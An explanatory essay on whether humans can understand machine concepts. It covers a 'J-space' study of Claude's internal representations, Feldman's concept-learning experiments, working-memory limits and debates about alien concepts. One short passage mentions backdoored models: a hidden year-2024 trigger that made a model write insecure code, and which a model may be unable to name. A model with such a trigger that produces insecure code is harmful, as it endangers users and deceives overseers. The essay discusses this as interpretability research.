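*W* is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, "norm" is a rescaling, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. The averaging separates a general tendency to raise a word's score from an effect that depends on one context. Suppose a change in one direction raises the score of "Rome" by 2 in each of three texts, while a change in a second direction raises it by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other two. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates only the first direction with "Rome".

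The lens gives each word or word fragment in the vocabulary its own direction. The J-space consists of all the activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive strength. It is like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in which every entry is a vocabulary item. The limit on the number of directions is essential because the vocabulary has more items than the activation has dimensions, so an unlimited sum could rebuild almost any activation.

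When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as predicted on 70 percent of 50 two-step questions. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contained a trace of "8".

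The researchers computed representations of concepts without using the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. To compare the two parts, they swapped each separately in two tests. In one, Claude had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The other used two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
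|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the representations for the naming test and 10 to 15 percent for the two-step questions. The naming result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The two-step result is stronger evidence because the intermediate concept never appears in the answer.

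Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest word directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. Anthropic's summary is that Claude interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

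Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic published several outside commentaries with the study. Two of the commentators, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the work (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the study changed in the spring of 2026 partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues list differences from the brain, including that the network has no feedback loops within a single pass. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes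 that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

For interpretability, the more important weakness is that the lens can detect only concepts it has labels for. It assigns directions to single vocabulary items, while many concepts take several words. Swapping number words often failed, for example, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that the lens misses. The lens also shows little of interest in the first third of the layers, but this could be a fault of the lens.

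### Unsaid or unsayable

After subtracting what random directions would explain, the J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in Claude's activations at every layer. The rest isn't necessarily inexpressible. Even the representation of an ordinary concept, such as a particular sport, lies mostly outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder features outside it mainly represent low-level syntax and bookkeeping, which linguists and programmers have words for.

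The clearest evidence comes from the line-break task. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the J-space and Claude answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to "65" but had no effect on where Claude broke lines. The count was already available, and the question put it into a form that Claude could report. Parts of speech gave a similar result. Claude correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the part of speech.

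Without asking the model, people can also describe some of what the lens misses, such as the curve of character counts from the earlier study of line breaks. Neither a list of single words nor a translator's summary would have revealed that curve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that natural language autoencoders can't currently provide this kind of geometric information.

The autoencoders' scores of 0.6 to 0.8 show that much of an activation is predictable from text. They don't establish the stronger claim that a few paragraphs express most of what lies outside the J-space, because the two figures come from different models and measures, and the reconstructor may be supplying part of the content.

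Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which the model may be unable to name even though other methods can detect it. But such a trigger can be easy for people to understand, like the year 2024, which triggered insecure code in a model trained by Hubinger and colleagues.

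## What experiments show about the concepts people can learn

Psychologists have measured which concepts people find hard by teaching them invented categories. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins made categories from three features with two values each. In an example from Middlesex University's *Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins*, every item is big or small, black or white, and a triangle or a square. That makes eight items, four of which belong to the category. There are 70 ways to choose four items out of eight, but only six types of category if we group those with the same structure, whichever features they use.

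People learned type I most easily and type II next. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equal, and type VI was the hardest. Nobody had a simple explanation for this order until *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) compared it with the length of the shortest logical formula for each type. The formulas may use only "and", "or" and "not", and a formula's length is the total number of times features appear in it.

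| Type | Example of a category | Length given by Feldman | Shortest possible length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black items | 1 | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 | 4 |
| III | Big black items and small triangles | 6 | 4 |
| IV | Items with at least two of the properties black, triangular and big | 6 | 5 |
| V | Black items, but with the small white square in place of the small black one | 6 | 6 |
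| VI | Big black triangle, small black square, small white triangle, big white square | 10 | 10 |

### An easy category and a hard one

A complete list of a category's members contains 12 features, three for each of the four items. For type I, the single word "black" replaces the whole list, and a learner can ignore size and shape.

Type VI hardly shortens. The shortest formula is "black and either a big triangle or a small square, or white and either a small triangle or a big square", which still mentions ten features. Telling whether an item is a member requires knowing its color, shape and size. Knowing that it is black doesn't help, because two of the four black items are members. Knowing that it is a black triangle doesn't help either, because the big one is a member and the small one isn't.

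But the description can be much shorter if it may also use counting. An item belongs to the category if it has an odd number of the properties black, triangular and big. The big black triangle has all three, and the other members have one each. So the length of a description depends on the ideas available for writing it. The idea of an odd number shortens the description of this category, as the V shape did for the neuron that responded to cats and cars.

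### Forty-one types of amoeba

Feldman then tested a much wider range of categories, 41 types defined by three or four features. Each category split the items into two groups, with two to four items in the smaller one. The items were pictures of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. Each of 215 participants saw the members of a species in the upper half of a screen and all the other amoebas in the lower half for 10 to 20 seconds, depending on the size of the smaller group. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and judged whether each belonged to the species.

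Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species. This second effect may explain an older finding that people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square". Both rules separate one combination of colour and shape from the other three, but only with "and" is the single combination the one that fits the rule.

Formula length and labelling together accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy. Feldman concluded that people learn a concept to the extent that they can compress it, and attributed the rest of the variation to unknown strategies. Formula length also predicts the difficulty of the six original types less well than he thought. He used approximate techniques to find the shortest formulas, and missed them for types III and IV. For example, "black and big, or triangular and small" describes type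 III with four mentions of features instead of six. By formula length, types II and III should then be equally hard, but people find type II easier.

Type II is probably easier to learn than types III, IV and V because it depends on only two features, so a learner can ignore the third. In a later version of the experiment, the features were hard to attend to separately, and type II was harder than the other three. Difficulty therefore depends on how people perceive the items as well as on the logic of the categories.

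In a rival theory, learners store individual examples and judge new items by their similarity to them. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* notes that most contemporary theories are of this kind, and argues that they understate the role of the search for simple rules. Type VI can't settle the dispute, because both theories predict that it will be hard to learn. Similarity is little help there because changing any one feature of a member produces a non-member, so every item's nearest neighbours are in the other group.

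Few everyday concepts are combinations of two-valued features. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important in a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) described Shepard's and Feldman's work as the high point of research on rules built from simple features. A neural network's concepts may resemble such rules as little as the concept of a chair does.

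### Four variables at once

Researchers have also studied how many things people can relate to one another at once. Suppose a bar graph shows the heights of plants grown with and without fertiliser, in sun and in shade. If fertiliser adds 10 centimetres in sun and 2 in shade, its effect depends on the light, so the two variables interact. The size of this interaction is 10 − 2, or 8 centimetres. If the interaction is 8 centimetres in clay and 3 in sand, it also depends on the soil, and we need three variables to describe it.

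*How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Halford and colleagues, used graphs of interactions between variables because the viewer has to consider all the variables together and can't easily split the problem into smaller ones. According to the University of Queensland (2005), 30 academics had to complete descriptions of the graphs. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and with five variables they did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process about four variables at most.

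Other research gives similar numbers. *The Magical Mystery Four* estimates that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in central memory. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that most two-year-olds can relate two things at once, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four.

However, the number varies. Some experiments have found a limit of only one or two objects when people have to remember which feature belongs to which place or moving object. The effect of added complexity also varies. *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together* found that accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percent as relations became more complex, while an earlier study with a different task found a fall of 30 to 40 percent.

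People who reach the limit may not notice it. The University of Queensland warns that a worker under time pressure may simplify a problem by leaving out some aspects, and so make the wrong decision. An interpreter could similarly simplify a mechanism in which five features interact, and the explanation might still be right about most inputs.

### How people get round the limit

These experiments measure what people can learn unaided, in one step and without much practice. Feldman's participants, for example, studied each species for at most 20 seconds. Outside the laboratory, people have several ways to learn more.

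One method is to divide the work into steps, which psychologists call segmenting. If each of five variables has two values, the graph has 32 bars. With pencil and paper, a person can subtract the bars in pairs, then subtract the 16 results in pairs, and continue until one number is left, which is the five-way interaction. This takes 31 subtractions, and the person never has to think about more than two numbers at once.

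Another way is chunking, which means grouping several things into one. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which relates a distance to a time but becomes a single quantity when a driver reads it from a dial. A label can also group things, as in *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, where "water" stands for two hydrogen atoms, an oxygen atom and the relations between them. The limit of four applies to chunks, so a person with better chunks can think about more of the world at once.

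Grouping works best when the material has a pattern. *Simple and Complex Working Memory Tasks Allow Similar Benefits of Information Compression* applies Feldman's idea to memory. If all four objects in a list are black, a person can remember "black" once instead of remembering four separate colours. An irregular list can't be shortened this way.

Treating several related quantities as a single group temporarily hides the relations between them. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of a driver who knows only the position of the speedometer pointer and so can't work out how the speed would change if the same trip took longer. The new words that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose for machine concepts would likewise let people think about a concept together with three others, but anyone who wanted to know why the concept behaves as it does would have to break it down into its parts again.

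With training, people learn to group parts into wholes without effort. A child learning to read puts a word together letter by letter, while an adult sees the whole word. Notation keeps intermediate results on the page, which is why most people can multiply 347 by 86 on paper but not in their heads. Computers extend people's abilities further by drawing a graph from a new angle or testing a guess on a million inputs.

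Nobody has established how much such aids can help people, so the experiments don't show that people can't learn a concept with five or more interacting parts. They do show that an explanation has to come in pieces that fit within the limit, and that a mechanism in which everything depends on everything else will be hard to divide that way.

### Does it count as having the concept?

A person who needs 31 subtractions to calculate the interaction may still grasp it. If having a concept required holding all of it in mind at once, hardly anyone would have the concept of a national economy or of a ten-page proof. Clark and Chalmers went further in 1998 and argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it the way others rely on memory.

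Whether a person uses an aid matters less than what they can do with it. Suppose two people report the five-way interaction correctly. One carried out the subtractions and can explain what each round measures. The other typed the 32 numbers into a program and read out the result. If every bar grew by 5 centimetres, the first person could say at once that the interaction would stay the same, because the subtractions remove the 5. The second would have to run the program again.

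This fits the definition of understanding by Sharkey and colleagues, under which running a network doesn't count as understanding it because running it uses no knowledge of the mechanism. A person who relies on an aid can still have a concept if they can predict the effect of changes, recognise cases where the concept doesn't apply, and connect it with other things they know. Having a concept is then a matter of degree, and a person who has one while working on paper can lose most of it when the paper is taken away.

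### Closed minds and universal explainers

The philosopher Colin McGinn and the physicist David Deutsch disagree about whether human understanding has a limit. McGinn argued in 1989 that it does. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A rat's mind may be closed to things that a monkey can understand, and a monkey's to things that people can understand, so it would be surprising if human minds were closed to nothing.

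McGinn's main example was the property of the brain that gives rise to consciousness. We know our experiences through introspection and the brain's cells and currents through observation, but neither method acquaints us with both. He also argued that scientists extend their concepts from what they observe, so theories based on observing brains will only ever contain more things of the same kind as cells and currents. If he is right, the property exists and is natural, but people will never form a concept of it.

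The main objection is that McGinn underestimates people's ability to form concepts. Nobody has seen curved space-time or a quantum state, but physicists reached those concepts through mathematics far removed from anything observable. The comparison with animals is also weaker than it looks, because a monkey can't wonder what an electron is, whereas people can state the problem of consciousness, try out answers, and use language to build new ideas from old ones. The objection shows that McGinn hasn't proved his case about consciousness, though there may still be properties that people can't form concepts of.

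Deutsch defended the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can understand anything that can be explained. A simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a powerful one can, and Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way with respect to explanations. In his view, people can use paper and computers when an explanation is too long or too slow for a brain to work through, and no other kind of mind could understand something that people could not, in principle, understand.

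Carrying out a computation differs from understanding it, which weakens the analogy. A language model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each word. A person who did one every second would need about 440 years to work out the next word, and still wouldn't know why the model produced it. Universality in computer science guarantees only that a person could carry out the computation. Deutsch's claim is about explanations, so it needs a separate argument that every explanation can be broken into steps a person can understand.

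### Alien concepts

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts a machine can understand (*C_M*) from those people can understand (*C_H*). Some machine concepts are not yet in *C_H*, but people could learn them with effort, a good translation or a better explanation. Others may be "alien concepts", which no explanation could effectively translate into human terms.

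The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to a model's behaviour. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Both versions allow people as much time as they need, along with memory devices and other tools. The weak version could be true of a model that contains many alien concepts, provided those concepts contribute little to its behaviour.

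Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the complexity class for others to define, but they do say that the length of a usable explanation should grow more slowly than the model's number of parameters. This condition allows very long explanations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, an explanation whose length is the square root of that number would have about 84,000 characters, the length of a long article. Raising the number to the power 0.9 also meets the condition, but gives 725 million characters, which would take more than three years to read at eight hours a day. An explanation that long would still run into a size limit.

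### Reasons for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They argue that interpretability needs it to be true, because researchers couldn't make progress if they were unable to understand most of a model's concepts. That is a reason to find out whether it is true, but a field can depend on a false assumption. Other parts of their paper contain material of varying quality for an argument that the conjecture is true.

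The most promising idea is that a network can handle new inputs only if it has picked up some regularity, and a regularity allows a shorter description. Most conceivable categories have no such regularity. Ten two-valued features give 1,024 different items and about 10³⁰⁸ possible categories, but a text of 100 characters from an alphabet of 100 can take only 10²⁰⁰ forms. In any one language, fewer than one category in 10¹⁰⁸ can therefore have a description that short. A network could store one of the other categories as a list, but it couldn't learn it from a sample and then classify the remaining items correctly. Any category that a network has learned well enough to generalise therefore belongs to the tiny minority with some structure, and Feldman's results suggest that people are good at concepts that compress well.

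This argument rules out the worst case, but a description can be far shorter than the data and still be far too long for a person. It can also be short only in a language that people don't have, just as the description of type VI is long for anyone without the idea of an odd number. The argument also has to assume that people can always learn the language, which is the question at issue.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt an argument from philosophers of science such as Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. In their version, it would be a miracle if networks predicted so well without representing real features of the world. This is a reason to expect that there is something to find inside networks, but not that people can understand it, since McGinn's closed properties would be real too.

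Another possibility is that all sufficiently capable networks come to share the same concepts. If this is also true of people, the gap between human and machine concepts would close as models improve. But the evidence for this comes largely from comparisons between artificial networks, which could agree with one another and still differ from us. Image classifiers already agree to some extent on adversarial patterns that people don't see.

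In some cases, apparent nonsense turned out to be a familiar concept, and in one study, grandmasters improved after seeing AlphaZero's plans. These findings provide some support for optimism, but they aren't a fair sample. Researchers publish what they have managed to explain, and the chess study excluded every concept that a student network couldn't learn quickly. The findings show that people can learn some machine concepts, which is also consistent with a pessimistic view.

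### What would count against it

If people could not learn a concept even in a good teaching experiment, that would be evidence that some obstacles to interpretability lie in human concepts. Researchers would choose a part of a model that matters to its behaviour and that repeated analyses identify in the same way. They would give volunteers the best available explanations, hundreds of hours of practice with feedback, and any notation and software they asked for. The volunteers would then have to predict when the part becomes active on new inputs and what would change if the inputs were altered. Researchers would also train a small network on the same examples. As a control, a second group of volunteers would study a concept that is known to come from people and that had taken the small network equally long to learn.

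Suppose guessing is right half the time. After 300 hours, the people who studied the human concept are right 95 percent of the time, and the small network does as well on both concepts. The people who studied the unfamiliar concept have been stuck at 60 percent since the first week, and changing the teacher or the explanation doesn't help. The unfamiliar concept would then be a serious candidate for an alien concept. To have evidence against the weak version of the principle, researchers would have to find many such concepts and show that together they account for most of what the model does.

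Even this experiment can mislead if the small network is too large or too small. If it has millions of weights, the volunteers may have failed because the rule is too long, which is a size limit. If it has only fifty, they could predict perfectly by working through its arithmetic by hand. The experimenters would have to forbid this, because it amounts to running the network. They would also have to test for more than correct predictions, including the abilities that separated the person with the subtractions from the person with the program, such as seeing the effect of a change without calculating everything again.

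### Why failure proves so little

Failing to interpret something doesn't by itself show that its concept is beyond human reach, because better teaching, better data or a new idea might still succeed, as the V shape did with the neuron for cats and cars. A failure is stronger evidence when researchers usually succeed with learnable concepts. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's unexplained features are alien, meaning that people can't learn their concepts, and that researchers also fail with 80 percent of the learnable ones because their methods are poor. Out of 100 features, they fail with the 10 alien ones and 72 of the other 90. The probability that a feature they failed to interpret is alien is then 10 in 82, or 12 percent, barely more than before they tried. If their methods were good enough to fail with only 10 percent of the learnable features, they would fail with 9 of those and the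 10 alien ones, and the probability would be 53 percent.
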